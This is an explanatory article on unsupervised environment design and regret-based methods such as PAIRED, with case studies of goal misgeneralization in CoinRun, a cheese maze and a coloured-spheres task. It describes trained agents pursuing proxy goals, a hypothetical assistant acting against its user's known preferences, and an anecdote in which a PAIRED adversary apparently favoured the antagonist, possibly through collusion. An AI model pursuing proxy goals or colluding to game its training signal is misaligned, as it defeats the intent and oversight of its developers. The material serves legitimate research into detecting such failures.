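# Unsupervised environment design as an automated search for environments in which a trained agent fails

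## Environments with adjustable settings, and what regret measures

Unsupervised environment design is a family of methods in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error from a numerical reward. Ordinarily a person builds the environments in which the program trains. In unsupervised environment design, an algorithm chooses them, usually by searching for environments in which the program currently falls furthest short of what is achievable. *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design* (Dennis, Jaques and colleagues, 2020) introduced the name and the formal framework to address a practical problem. A developer who wants a robot to pick objects out of warehouse bins can easily say that the objects may lie anywhere, but can hardly list every arrangement that will matter. Even with a complete list, the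 developer would need a long time to turn it into training environments.

Dennis and colleagues hoped that the same search would also find troublesome cases before a system went into real use. Developers otherwise look for these cases by hand, by training an agent, changing its surroundings and watching for odd behaviour. How much of this work an algorithm can take over is an open question. It is also unclear whether the failures it finds occur because the agent is pursuing the wrong goal or merely because it lacks a skill.

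### Levels and the level space

An agent is a program that receives observations from an environment, chooses actions and collects rewards. Its policy, usually a neural network, is the rule that turns observations into actions, and training adjusts the policy. The return of an attempt is the sum of its rewards, each multiplied by a discount factor γ, slightly below 1, once for every step that passes before it arrives, so later rewards count for less. With γ = 0.98, a reward of 1 that comes after eleven steps is worth about 0.8. Since luck affects any single attempt, researchers use the expected return, the average over many attempts.

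For example, a maze on a square grid might have three adjustable settings: which cells hold walls, where the agent starts, and where the goal is. Fixing all three produces one concrete maze, which researchers call a level. The level space is the set of all levels that the settings can produce. Even on a grid of five cells by five, there are 600 ways to place the start and the goal, and each of the other 23 cells either holds a wall or does not, so the space contains about five billion levels. No agent can practise on all of them. *PACE* (2026), which presents one of the newer methods, gives this as the reason for selecting training levels carefully.

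Dennis and colleagues describe an environment with adjustable settings as an underspecified partially observable Markov decision process:

M = ⟨A, O, Θ, S, T, I, R, γ⟩

Seven of the eight entries describe any ordinary environment. S is the set of states, A is the set of actions, and T gives the probability of each next state after the agent acts. I determines which observation from the set O the agent receives in each state; in many mazes, the agent sees only a few cells in front of it. R assigns the rewards, and γ is the discount factor. The eighth entry, Θ, is the set of possible settings. Choosing one setting θ from Θ turns M into an ordinary environment M(θ), called a level. The general definition allows the settings to change at every time step, which suits a simulated robot subject to varying forces. A single θ is enough for a maze because its walls don't move. The expected return of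 policy π on level θ is V(π, θ).

The simplest way to train on a level space is domain randomization. A program draws each training level at random, commonly from a uniform distribution, and training raises the agent's average return over these levels. The distribution does not change as the agent improves. Dennis and colleagues also point out that randomly placed blocks seldom line up into walls, so an agent can practise on many random grids without seeing much that resembles a maze.

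### Finding the misleading factor by hand

Randomization can also correct an agent's failures. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained a simulated mouse to find cheese in mazes where the cheese always lay in the upper right corner. When they then put the cheese in random places, the mouse ignored it and went to the corner. They also tried varying the cheese's position during training, within progressively larger regions at the corner. The agent kept relying on location until the region was quite large.

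A convenient name for this procedure is the train-probe-randomize loop:

1. Train the agent.
2. Probe it, by changing something in the environment to see what it tracks.
3. Randomize the factor that misled it, and train again.

The same researchers applied the loop to the video game CoinRun, where their agent had learned to run to the end of the level rather than to the coin.

Probing is the hard step because a developer must first know what to vary. Langosco and colleagues knew to move the cheese because they had fixed it in the corner themselves. A developer who had not noticed the regularity would have no reason to test it, and a rich environment contains far more regularities than anyone notices. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, regard the need to anticipate every relevant kind of variety as a core difficulty. In one of their examples, an imaginary assistant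 arranges Alice's social life before the COVID-19 pandemic and learns to book restaurants. When the pandemic comes, it keeps booking restaurants, although it knows that she prefers video calls. The training period included no pandemic, just as it included no major world war, and hardly anyone would have listed a pandemic as a factor to vary.

Changing factors one at a time may not be enough either. Twenty factors with two values each allow twenty single changes to a given environment but more than a million combinations, and a misleading cue might make the agent fail in only a few of them.

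An algorithm that searches for levels where the agent does badly is appealing because the developer does not have to guess which factor causes the failure. It could find a maze with the cheese far from the corner even if nobody had suspected that the corner mattered. It can do so only if the level space contains such mazes, which requires the developer to have made the position of the cheese adjustable.

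### Wrong goals and missing skills

The mouse found its way through unfamiliar mazes but went to the wrong place. Its proxy goal was to go to the corner. In training, a proxy goal calls for nearly the same behaviour as the intended goal, but elsewhere it calls for different behaviour. Goal misgeneralization occurs when an agent keeps its skills in a new situation but uses them to pursue a proxy goal. A capability failure occurs when an agent does badly in a new situation because it lacks the necessary skill.

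Langosco and colleagues illustrate the difference with policies that solve a maze with a fixed start and a fixed goal. A robust policy copes with changes to both positions. If the goal is moved, a policy that has learned a proxy goal reliably walks to the goal's old location. If the start is moved, a policy that has only memorized a sequence of moves gets stuck.

Goal misgeneralization can occur even when the reward is correct. The mouse earned reward only for reaching the cheese, but in its training mazes the cheese was always in the corner. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) removes the reward function R from the formal definition of the environment, so that two reward functions, one for the intended goal and one for the proxy goal, can be applied to the same levels. In a maze with the cheese in the corner, both functions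 reward the same behavior. A maze with the cheese elsewhere is a distinguishing level, meaning one on which pursuing the proxy goal lowers the return under the intended goal.

For a failure to count as goal misgeneralization, Shah and colleagues also require that the agent be capable of achieving the intended goal in the new situation. Their provisional test is whether a small amount of further tuning would get the agent to achieve it. If not, they count the case as a capability failure. The distinction affects the remedy. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) gives the example of agents that plan with two learned models, one of how the world works and one of what earns reward. Improving the world model should reduce capability failures, but if the reward model is systematically biased, the same improvement makes the agent better at reaching the wrong goal.

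### Regret, and three ways of choosing levels

A search for bad performance needs a number to search on. A low return is a poor candidate, because some levels offer little return to anyone. Regret corrects for this. It is the best return any policy could get on a level minus the return the agent gets there:

Regret(π, θ) = max over π′ of V(π′, θ) − V(π, θ)

Here π′ ranges over all possible policies. Regret is never negative, and it is zero when the agent does as well on the level as any policy could. The best achievable return is unknown for most levels of interest, so practical methods estimate it. PAIRED, the algorithm of Dennis and colleagues, uses a second agent's return as the estimate.

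Suppose a level space has only three levels. The first is an open room with the goal close to the start. The second is a winding maze with a long route to the goal, so discounting reduces the best possible return to 0.8. The third is a maze in which walls completely enclose the goal.

| Level | Best possible return | Agent's return | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open room | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Winding maze | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.7 |
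| Maze with a walled-off goal | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Choosing levels at random gives each one a third of the training time, so a third goes to a maze where the agent can never earn anything and another third to a room where it can gain at most 0.1 more.

A rule that picks the level with the lowest return will pick the maze with the walled-off goal in every round, because no amount of practice lifts the return above 0. The agent learns nothing there, since it earns 0 whatever it does. The rule does not distinguish hard levels from impossible ones, and as long as rewards are never negative, no possible level can score lower than an impossible one. The problem gets worse when an adversary, the part of a training system that chooses or builds levels, can place the walls itself. Enclosing the goal is then the surest way to a low return, and Dennis and colleagues saw such adversaries produce mazes with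 unreachable goals.

The winding maze has the highest regret, since the agent could gain another 0.7 in return there. Suppose that practice raises its return on that level to 0.75 while its performance elsewhere stays the same. Regret on the winding maze drops to 0.05, and the open room, at 0.1, becomes the next choice. The walled-off maze is never chosen while the agent can still improve on another level. Regret affects only which levels the agent trains on. Its training on each level is the same as before, because the best possible return there does not depend on the agent, and raising its return by 0.2 therefore lowers its regret by exactly 0.2.

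A regret of 0.7 does not identify the cause of the failure, because a mouse that gets lost in the winding maze and one that walks straight to the wrong corner can have the same regret.

Choosing training levels at random does more harm when more of the levels are impossible. Furelos-Blanco, Pert and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Fixed Tasks*, tested an extreme case by pairing random instructions with random arrangements of rooms, so that most pairs made no sense (for example, an instruction to open a red door where there was no door). Agents trained on the random pairs solved almost nothing, while agents trained on pairs with high estimated regret did far better. The gap would probably be much smaller in a level space where nearly every level is solvable.

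### Laplace, Wald and Savage

All three rules have older counterparts in decision theory, for choosing an action without knowing how probable the various circumstances are. Milnor (1951), in *Games Against Nature*, studied criteria for such choices axiomatically, and Dennis and colleagues follow his terminology. Laplace's principle of insufficient reason treats all circumstances as equally likely and selects the action with the best average payoff, which corresponds to domain randomization with a uniform distribution. Wald's maximin principle selects the action whose worst outcome is best. Savage's criterion replaces each payoff with its shortfall from the best payoff available in the same circumstances, then selects the action whose largest shortfall is smallest. TU Delft's *Lecture Slides Chapter 10* (2010) recommends Savage's criterion for elected politicians, who may have to justify a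 decision later.

In reinforcement learning the policies take the place of the actions and the levels take the place of the circumstances. This gives two aims for training:

Maximin return: max over π of min over θ of V(π, θ)

Minimax regret: min over π of max over θ of Regret(π, θ)

When the level space includes the walled-off maze, maximin return cannot rank policies, because an expert and a beginner both have a worst return of 0. Dennis and colleagues give an example in which it ranks them badly. Policy A earns 0 on each of two levels, while policy B earns 100 on one and −1 on the other. Maximin return favours A because its worst return is 0 rather than −1. The largest regret is 100 for A and 1 for B, so minimax regret favours B. A uniform average would also favour B here, but it chooses badly in another of their examples, where it ranks a policy that guarantees success on every level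 and averages 75 below policies that average 80 without that guarantee.

They also prove that minimax regret selects a policy that succeeds on every solvable level, under three conditions. Each outcome must count as a success or a failure. The gap in reward between the worst success and the best failure must be wider than the spread of rewards within either class. Some policy must succeed on every solvable level. That policy's regret stays below the gap on every level, while a policy that fails on a solvable level has regret there at least as large as the gap, so the failing policy cannot have the smallest maximum regret.

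The guarantee holds for training only if the agent and the adversary reach a Nash equilibrium, where neither could gain by changing only its own behaviour. *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation* (2026) states this condition. A real training run may not reach such an equilibrium.

The guarantee also concerns the whole level space, but an agent trains on only part of it. The explainer *Unsupervised Environment Design for Zero-Shot Transfer in Reinforcement Learning* describes three small training mazes in which a trail of blue tiles leads to the goal. In one of them, a route over black tiles is shorter. An agent that recognizes each maze and recalls its shortest route has zero regret on all three. An agent that always follows the blue tiles has some regret on the maze with the shortcut, but only this agent reaches the goal in a fourth maze that neither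 has seen.

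## Two proxy goals found by hand: CoinRun and the coloured spheres

Researchers have run the train-probe-randomize loop by hand on two agents that turned out to pursue proxy goals. One played the video game CoinRun, and the other followed a guide around a simulated 3D world. Both cases date from around 2022 and the agents are tiny by today's standards, but the researchers documented each step, including those an automated search would have to take over.

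### Moving the coin

CoinRun is a two-dimensional platform game. The character starts at the far left of a level, and a single coin lies at the far right, beyond fixed and moving obstacles that kill on contact. *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) introduced the game to measure whether an agent trained on some levels can play levels it has never seen. A program generates a practically unlimited number of levels with widely varying layouts, but the coin is always at the far right. The game could therefore measure whether running and jumping carried over to new levels, but not whether an agent was heading for the coin or for the right-hand end.

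Langosco and colleagues trained their agent on 100,000 of these levels for 200 million time steps. The agent received only the screen's pixels and learned by proximal policy optimization, a standard algorithm that limits how far each update can change the policy. Its network had two outputs, an actor that chooses the next move and a critic that estimates future reward. The only reward was 10 for reaching the coin, which also ended the attempt.

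The researchers, who had met through the AI Safety Camp research programme, moved the coin to demonstrate a failure that writers on AI safety had discussed only in theory. *Objective Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Koch, Langosco and colleagues, 2021), an earlier version of their paper, gives three conditions for such a demonstration. The training levels must vary enough that the agent learns robust skills instead of memorizing sequences of moves. Some proxy must track the reward during training, and it must stop tracking the reward in the test levels. CoinRun already met the first two conditions, and putting the coin in random (but reachable) places met the third.

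In the test levels, the agent generally ran past the coin to the end, dodging enemies and obstacles on the way, though it sometimes ran into the coin by accident. This happened in all ten training runs, each with a different random seed, so one unlucky run can't explain the result.

Moving the coin did not show which proxy the agent had learned, because "move right" and "go to the tall wall at the end" predict the same behaviour on an ordinary level. Further experiments by Langosco and colleagues favoured "move right" for the actor, while the critic, another part of the same network, had learned to value the location at the end of the level.

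To check whether the agent's skill had survived, Langosco and colleagues counted two outcomes separately. In a capability failure, the agent died or got stuck and so reached neither the coin nor the end. In goal misgeneralization, it missed the coin but reached the end. They counted capability failures on levels like those used in training, where the coin is usually at the end, and goal misgeneralization on levels with a randomly placed coin. Because the two rates come from different levels, the capability failure rate is weaker evidence about the test levels than it may look. This is probably a minor problem, since an agent that reaches the far end of a test level can still run and jump. Their slides also include a capability failure in the same game, which they caused by changing the contrast of the agent's image.

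### How much did the coin matter?

An agent that ignores the coin will still touch it fairly often, because the coin is often on its path. Langosco and colleagues therefore estimated how often an agent would run into an invisible coin. Even their agent trained only with the coin at the end of the level missed it less often than this baseline, which may mean that the agent was slightly attracted to the coin. Shah and colleagues repeated the experiment with a different training algorithm and found almost no such attraction. Their agent earned nearly identical rewards whether the coin was visible or invisible.

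In a later replication, Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (*CoinRun*, 2023) trained an agent in the same way and tested it on 50,000 levels with a randomly placed coin. It got the coin in 59.13% of them, while a program that chose at random between moving right, jumping right and moving down to the right got it in 55.50%. The small difference suggests that the agent was slightly better than the random program at surviving the trip, not that it was looking for the coin and often failing to get there. In one recording, the agent repeatedly jumps against the right-hand wall with the coin visible behind it.

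### Two percent of levels

Langosco and colleagues then trained further agents with the coin placed randomly in a fixed share of the training levels. The early version of the paper lists shares of 0, 2, 3, 6 and 11 percent, and the graph in the published version extends to 20 percent. At 2 percent, or about 2,000 levels in a training set of 100,000, goal misgeneralization was already much rarer, and larger shares reduced it further. The levels with a randomly placed coin are distinguishing levels. An agent that runs past the coin on one of them earns nothing, so training discourages this behaviour.

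Shah and colleagues instead placed the coin anywhere in the rightmost 20% of every level. Agents trained this way then collected coins anywhere in the level. The mouse in the cheese maze, by contrast, kept heading for the corner until the cheese had varied over quite a large region. So we should be careful about generalizing from the 2 percent figure, which comes from one game and one training setup. Shah and colleagues also acknowledge that the concept of goal misgeneralization does not predict which goal training will produce.

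### The expert and the anti-expert

The second agent had to visit coloured spheres in the right order, in a 3D world full of obstacles. The order was chosen at random for each attempt. The agent was rewarded for each correct sphere and penalised for each wrong one, and it could observe the rewards it had received so far. Five spheres allow 120 orders, so finding the right one by trial can incur many penalties.

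The agent's designers wanted it to learn by watching others, so they often paired it with a scripted bot, called the expert, that visited the spheres in the correct order. The expert could vanish partway through an attempt, and the agent then had to remember the order. Following the expert earned no reward in itself, but the agent was also trained to predict the expert's relative position, which encouraged it to keep track of the expert. Following worked because the expert was always right. By the end of training, the agent typically visited the spheres in the correct order on its first try.

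Ed Hughes, one of the agent's designers, alerted Shah and colleagues to the problem. They replaced the expert with an "anti-expert", a bot that always goes to a wrong sphere next, and kept it present for the whole attempt. The agent followed the anti-expert throughout, collecting repeated penalties, and scored far worse than a random policy. Ideally, it would have followed the bot to the first two spheres, detected the penalty at the second, and then explored to find the right order.

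They also ran a test in which they flipped the agent's view upside down. The agent got stuck near the top of the map and did nothing coherent. The same trained agent thus failed in two quite different ways:

| | Flipped view | Anti-expert |
|---|---|---|
| What changed | The agent's observations | The partner's choice of spheres |
| What the agent did | Got stuck in one place | Followed the partner from sphere to sphere |
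| Skills still visible | None | Avoiding obstacles, following a partner |
| Reward | Doing nothing usually earns 0 or 1 | Well below zero |
| Kind of failure | Capability failure | Goal misgeneralization |

In CoinRun, a character that dies halfway and one that runs past the coin to the end both earn exactly 0, so they can be told apart only by what the character did. With the coloured spheres, the rewards differ because wrong spheres carry a penalty.

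The right-hand column of the table is less certain than the left because it assumes that the agent could have worked out the order from penalties. As evidence, Shah and colleagues note that the agent navigates well and had the information it needed. But an agent that could usually rely on a guide may have learned little about exploring by itself, in which case part of the failure would be a missing skill. Shah and colleagues' tuning test would help settle this.

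### What the researchers supplied

In both cases, someone suspected the proxy before the probe. The CoinRun group had noticed that the coin and the end of the level always coincide, and Hughes knew the agent he had helped to build. A guess also has to be specific enough to test. In another maze, Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line, then offered it a choice between a yellow gem and a red diagonal line. It went to the gem in 89% of 102 attempts, so colour mattered more than shape. The test could compare only the two features they had thought of.

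A policy that people can read may reduce the guesswork. *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (2026) describes an agent whose policy is a decision tree, a short sequence of explicit conditions. The agent trained in a small grid where the goal and a patch of lava never moved, and the flaw was visible in the tree before any test. The agent got stuck when the goal and lava were moved, which confirmed the flaw, and randomizing their positions in training fixed it. This looks more like a capability failure than a wrong goal, however. Reading a neural network is harder. Koch and colleagues mapped which pixels influenced their critic and could conclude that the end wall seemed to matter more than the coin, but not that the coin was unimportant.

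No level in the original CoinRun distinguishes getting the coin from reaching the end of the level, so people had to rewrite the level generator to reveal the proxy goal. For the coloured spheres, someone had to script a bot that visits them in the wrong order.

An agent may pursue the wrong goal even when its environment looks unchanged. Shah and colleagues trained an agent on a grid with apples, which earn reward, and monsters, which reduce it. Shields destroy monsters but earn nothing. Training attempts lasted 25 steps, and monsters were nearly always around for that long, so collecting shields was sensible. When attempts lasted 200 steps on the same map, the agent often destroyed all the monsters and then kept collecting shields, so it collected fewer apples. Training with attempts of 100 steps removed the problem.

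**A way to read the behaviour.** The category "reached the end without the coin" is useful only to someone who already suspects that the end is the proxy. Langosco and colleagues also proposed a more general criterion. Let τ be a trajectory, the record of what an agent did in one attempt. They compare two probabilities:

p_agt(τ) = Σ over R of p_agt(τ | R) · η_agt(R)

p_dev(τ) = Σ over d of p_dev(τ | d) · η_dev(d)

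The first probability is that of the trajectory if the agent were pursuing a goal, averaged over possible goals R. The second is averaged over devices d, which are fixed rules that map observations to actions without pursuing anything. The weights η_agt and η_dev are how plausible each goal or rule is beforehand. Goal misgeneralization occurs when the reward is low and the first probability is greater than the second on average.

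The test used a 20 by 20 grid. The candidate goals were the accessible squares, and the devices responded only to the type of cell in front of them. A direct walk to the wrong square is likely if that square is the goal and unlikely under most simple rules, whereas aimless wandering fits the devices better. The criterion removes the need to guess one particular proxy, but it still requires a list of candidate goals, which is easy to write for a grid and much harder for a rich environment.

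In CoinRun, the probe made it clear what to randomize. For the spheres, the agent's designers suggested training with a wider range of partner bots, but that leaves open which kinds of bad partner to include.

Armstrong and colleagues tried to automate part of this decision. Their system first learned from ordinary CoinRun levels, then explored 50 levels with a moved coin without receiving any reward information from them. It produced two candidate reward functions, one for reaching the coin and one for reaching the end. A person chose the coin function after seeing an image illustrating each, and the agent trained on it for another 100,000 steps. The agent then got the coin in 71.70% of levels, compared with 65.42% for a version that maximized the average of both functions without human input. The method is proprietary, and its developers tested it themselves on a single game. People had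 also moved the coin in the 50 levels before the system explored them.

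## PAIRED: an adversary rewarded for levels a second agent can solve

Dennis and colleagues estimate regret by training a second agent on the same levels and treating its return as the best available. Their algorithm, PAIRED (Protagonist Antagonist Induced Regret Environment Design), trains three neural networks together. The protagonist is the agent the developer ultimately wants. The antagonist is a second agent of the same design, used only to estimate how much return a level offers. The adversary builds the levels, and both agents play all of them.

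The adversary's reward is the antagonist's return minus the protagonist's, so it is highest on levels that the antagonist solves and the protagonist doesn't. The antagonist gets the same reward, and the protagonist gets the negative of it. The protagonist can't affect the antagonist's return, so it can shrink the difference only by raising its own.

### Building a maze in 52 moves

Most of the experiments used mazes on a 15 by 15 grid of tiles. Walls fill the border, which leaves 169 tiles for the adversary to use. It picks a tile in each of 52 moves. The first move sets the agent's starting position, the second sets the goal, and each of the other 50 puts a wall on the chosen tile. Picking an occupied tile adds no wall, so a maze can have fewer than 50 walls. Before each move the adversary observes the current grid, the move number, and fifty random numbers, which allow it to build a different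 maze each time. It gets a single reward for all 52 moves, after both agents have played the finished maze.

The agents observe much less, only a patch of five by five tiles and the direction they are facing. The goal is usually out of sight, so their networks include a memory. An agent that reaches the goal at step M, out of a maximum of T steps, earns

1 − 0.9 · M/T

and an agent that never reaches it earns 0.

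Dennis and colleagues also tried an adversary that moved through the grid tile by tile, choosing at each one whether to place the start, the goal, a wall or nothing. The agents did far worse, solving mazes with an average path length of about 2, compared with about 15 under the first scheme. This was probably because an untrained adversary, choosing at random, mostly built impossible mazes under the second scheme. Neither agent could earn any reward in those mazes, so the difference between their rewards stayed at zero and the adversary had nothing to learn from.

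### One pass through the loop

In practice each agent makes several attempts at a level, and the estimate of regret uses them differently for the two agents:

Estimated regret = antagonist's best return − protagonist's average return

Here is one round with invented numbers, taking T as 250 steps and ignoring discounting.

1. The adversary builds a maze with 38 wall tiles, in which the route to the goal bends around a long wall.
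2. The protagonist makes five attempts. It reaches the goal once, at step 125, for a return of 0.55, and fails the other four times. Its average is 0.11.
3. The antagonist makes five attempts. It reaches the goal twice, at steps 50 and 100, for returns of 0.82 and 0.64. Its best is 0.82.
4. The estimated regret is 0.82 − 0.11 = 0.71, and the adversary receives this as its reward.
5. The learning algorithm updates all three networks. Mazes like this one become more likely, and both agents get a little better at solving them.

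Using the antagonist's best attempt makes sense because a single success proves that the level is solvable. With the antagonist's average, 0.29, the adversary would have earned only 0.18 for the same maze. Dennis and colleagues report that using the best attempt reduced noise in the adversary's reward.

Suppose a few hundred rounds later the protagonist reaches the goal of this maze at step 60 on every attempt, for a return of about 0.78. The antagonist's best return is still 0.82, so the adversary's reward for this maze is now 0.04, and it has to build a different maze to earn more.

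Subtracting the other agent's score from an agent's reward at the end of an attempt would often punish the agent for reaching the goal, so the researchers spread the penalty over the steps of the attempt. In the example, the protagonist would lose 0.82/250, or about 0.003, at every step. They also tried training both agents on the ordinary maze reward and giving regret only to the adversary. This led to more complex behaviour, probably because an agent cannot observe the other agent, so the penalty acts as noise in its reward. For the tests on new mazes, however, they chose settings in which the agents optimize regret.

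### Impossible levels and easy ones

A maze with a walled-off goal gives both agents a return of 0 on every attempt, so the estimated regret is 0 and the adversary gets no reward for building one. This avoids the problem with adversaries that simply seek the lowest return, which can build unsolvable levels. The adversary needs no separate test of whether a level is solvable, because it gets a positive reward only if the antagonist solves the level.

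Among the levels that the protagonist fails, the easiest ones tend to give the adversary the highest reward. Suppose the protagonist always earns 0 on two mazes. If the antagonist solves the first in 30 steps, it and the adversary both earn 0.89. If it needs 200 steps to solve the second, both earn 0.28. The adversary should therefore prefer the first maze until the protagonist has learned to solve it, and only then turn to harder ones. The difficulty of the levels thus rises with the protagonist's ability, without a hand-written schedule.

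This preference depends on agents earning more for reaching the goal sooner. If reaching the goal earned a reward of 1 at any step and rewards were not discounted over time, the adversary would get the same reward for both mazes.

### What holds at equilibrium

Dennis and colleagues prove that the protagonist ends up with a minimax regret policy if two conditions hold. The three parties must be in Nash equilibrium, and the antagonist and the adversary must jointly give their best response to the protagonist, which means that they could not increase the difference even by both changing at once. In symbols, with π_P for the protagonist's policy, π_A for the antagonist's and θ for the level:

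π_P minimizes, over all policies π, the maximum over π_A and θ of V(π_A, θ) − V(π, θ)

The proof treats the antagonist and the adversary as one player, who plays a two-player zero-sum game against the protagonist. In such a game, an equilibrium strategy also minimizes the worst-case loss. The worst-case loss here is the true regret, because the maximum over π_A is the best return any policy could get on the level.

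The second condition is stronger than it looks. Suppose the adversary can build mazes with locked doors, but neither agent knows how to use a key. The adversary gains nothing by building these mazes, because the antagonist would fail them too. The antagonist gains nothing by learning to use keys, because no maze requires one. The three parties are therefore in equilibrium even though the protagonist can't open a locked door. If the adversary and antagonist changed together, they could create a large difference between the antagonist's and the protagonist's scores.

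Without the joint condition, Dennis and colleagues prove only that the protagonist does at least as well as the antagonist on every level. The protagonist could always copy the antagonist, so the antagonist's advantage cannot be above zero at equilibrium. If it were above zero on any other level, the adversary would have chosen that level. The result holds in the example with the keys, but it means little there because a weak antagonist is easy to match.

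The theorem that a minimax regret policy succeeds on every solvable level does not cover the maze reward. It requires the gap between the worst success and the best failure to exceed the spread of returns within either class. In the mazes, successes earn anything from 0.1 to almost 1, a spread of about 0.9, but the worst success earns only 0.1 more than a failure. A policy that reaches every goal slowly might earn 0.25 on a level where 0.95 is possible, a regret of 0.7. Another might reach the goal quickly in nearly every maze but give up on a long one where the best possible return is 0.3. Its largest regret could be 0.3, so minimax regret would select the policy that gives up. A smaller speed bonus would fix this. With a bonus of 0.4 instead of 0.9, successes would earn between 0.6 and 1, the condition would hold (again ignoring discounting), and easy levels would still give the adversary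 more reward.

A more basic problem is that PAIRED's guarantee holds only at an equilibrium. Monette, Letcher and colleagues (2025), in *An Optimisation Framework for Unsupervised Environment Design*, argue that training is unlikely to reach one. PAIRED's proofs use a simplified game with a finite list of deterministic policies, but in practice it trains neural networks that choose actions partly at random. Each side's objective then has many local optima, and there is no general proof that training will converge. In the alternative Monette and colleagues propose, the adversary adjusts only the probabilities of drawing each level from a fixed list. They prove that this method converges to a point where neither side can improve much by small steps, but their experiments use a version that doesn't meet the proof's assumptions, which they chose because it performed better.

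*SPADE* (2026) uses "hint-regret", a quantity related to regret, to reward a program that designs environments, and proves that the agent is optimal on every environment at every pure Nash equilibrium. Its assumptions guarantee that a single policy can be optimal on every environment, which is generally false in mazes where the agent sees only a few tiles and has to explore.

### Tests on mazes built by hand

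Dennis and colleagues compared PAIRED with domain randomization and with an adversary that seeks the lowest return, made by removing the antagonist from PAIRED. They also tried this adversary in a version with small populations of adversaries and agents. All experiments used five random seeds. During training, only the PAIRED adversary kept building solvable mazes with increasingly long routes, and only its agents kept learning to solve such mazes.

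They then tested the agents, with no further training, on six kinds of level. Two differed only in having an unusual number of wall tiles. All methods did fairly well on these, although the lowest-return adversary's agents were clearly worse on the one with 50 tiles. A third had four simple rooms. The other three, 16 Rooms, Labyrinth and Maze, were difficult human-designed layouts. Each of the five trained agents had ten trials on each level, so every percentage is based on 50 trials.

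PAIRED's agents solved Labyrinth in 40% of trials and Maze in 18%. Agents trained by the lowest-return adversary solved them in 10% and 0%, and agents trained by domain randomization never solved either. PAIRED's adversary had never seen a labyrinth, so its levels evidently taught the agents something useful about corridors. But the 18% on Maze is nine successes from five trained agents, and one or two good training runs could account for much of it. The researchers also tuned their settings partly on a different labyrinth and a different maze, so the test layouts were new to the agents but somewhat similar to those used in tuning.

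PAIRED's advantage over domain randomization has not held up well. *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation* repeated the comparison in similar mazes with eight test layouts, and the two methods did about equally well.

### The hopper, and an adversary that played favourites

The second experiment used the hopper, a simulated one-legged robot that must hop forward. The adversary applied an extra torque, or twisting force, to each of the robot's joints at every time step instead of setting a layout. After the robot had practiced for 100 rounds without interference, the adversary's strength grew over 300 rounds from a tenth of the robot's own to equal to it.

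The adversary trained to minimize the robot's return became strong enough to make hopping impossible, and the robot's reward fell to zero and stayed there. PAIRED's adversary kept the task feasible without a hand-tuned limit because it received no reward when the antagonist also fell over. When Dennis and colleagues later changed the robot's mass and friction, the PAIRED agents performed better.

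The adversary in this experiment knew only the number of the time step, and both agents received exactly the same torques. Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Finds A Way*, a collection of researchers' first-hand anecdotes, describe a trial of PAIRED in which the two agents were apparently treated differently. The adversary could change the resistance of a joint during an attempt, and training did not work. The adversary seemed to tell the two agents apart, pushing hard against the protagonist and making things easy for the antagonist. The researchers never established how it did so. The two agents may have developed different postures and movements that identified them. Since the adversary and the antagonist share a reward, the antagonist could even have learned to return to states that identified it to the adversary.

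The difference between the agents' returns measures regret only if both play the same level. When the adversary applies torques, it must therefore apply the same ones to both agents. A maze completed before either agent enters it is automatically the same for both.

### A yardstick that learns from the same levels

The antagonist trains on the same levels as the protagonist, so it is likely to lack the same skills. *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation* added a key and a locked door to the standard mazes, so that in a small share of random levels the agent had to fetch the key first. PAIRED did extremely poorly on test levels that required the key. The paper's explanation is that the antagonist could not use the key either, so the adversary had no incentive to build levels that required it.

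A shared proxy goal would be hidden in the same way. If both agents had learned to walk to the top right corner, neither would get any return in a maze with its goal elsewhere, and the adversary would get no reward for finding that maze. Using the antagonist's best attempt helps somewhat, because a single accidental arrival at the goal would create a difference between the agents. But it also creates a difference between two equally good agents on any level they solve only some of the time.

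Dennis and colleagues tried to strengthen the antagonist by giving the role to whichever agent was currently doing best, first in a population and then in a pair. Both versions beat domain randomization on the hard mazes, but neither did as well as the original PAIRED. The researchers point out that an antagonist that keeps changing cannot coordinate with the adversary, which the main theorem requires.

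### Stabilizing the three-way game

Mediratta, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Stabilizing Unsupervised Environment Design with a Learned Adversary*, examined why PAIRED does worse in practice than its theory suggests. The adversary is hard to train with reinforcement learning because it makes dozens of choices before receiving one reward, and a level that earned a reward earlier in training may not earn one later because both agents keep changing.

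They identified two failures. In the first, the adversary settles early on a narrow range of designs. In their mazes, it placed fewer and fewer walls as training went on, and the agents learned little that carried over to harder layouts. The second occurred in a car-racing game where the adversary draws a track by placing 12 points. The antagonist got ahead early, and simple tracks were enough to keep it ahead. The tracks became even simpler after about two million steps. After five million, the protagonist could not drive a plain round track, although the antagonist, trained with the same algorithm on the same tracks, could. The preference for easy levels depends on the protagonist learning from them, which did not happen here.

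They tried two main repairs. The first gives the adversary and both agents an entropy bonus, a small extra reward for keeping their choices varied. The second is behavioural cloning, in which the protagonist also learns to imitate the antagonist's actions, or each agent imitates the other. The table gives the share of test mazes solved, averaged over 12 layouts, by agents trained on mazes with 25 wall tiles or with up to 60. It also gives the mean return on 20 tracks modelled on Formula 1 circuits. The last row is a rival method that replays stored levels.

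| Method | Trained on 25 walls | Trained on 0–60 walls | Racing return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original PAIRED | 0.24 | 0.21 | 26 |
| Entropy bonus | 0.45 | 0.52 | 498 |
| One-way imitation | 0.18 | 0.49 | 129 |
| Two-way imitation | 0.18 | 0.11 | 220 |
| Entropy bonus and one-way imitation | 0.59 | 0.47 | 386 |
| Entropy bonus and two-way imitation | 0.39 | 0.45 | 641 |
| Replay method | 0.64 | 0.61 | 531 |

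The entropy bonus helped in every setting. Imitation was much less reliable, and the best combination differed each time. The repaired PAIRED clearly beat replay only in the racing game. These results may be slightly inflated, because three of the 12 mazes and three of the 20 tracks were also used to choose the settings.

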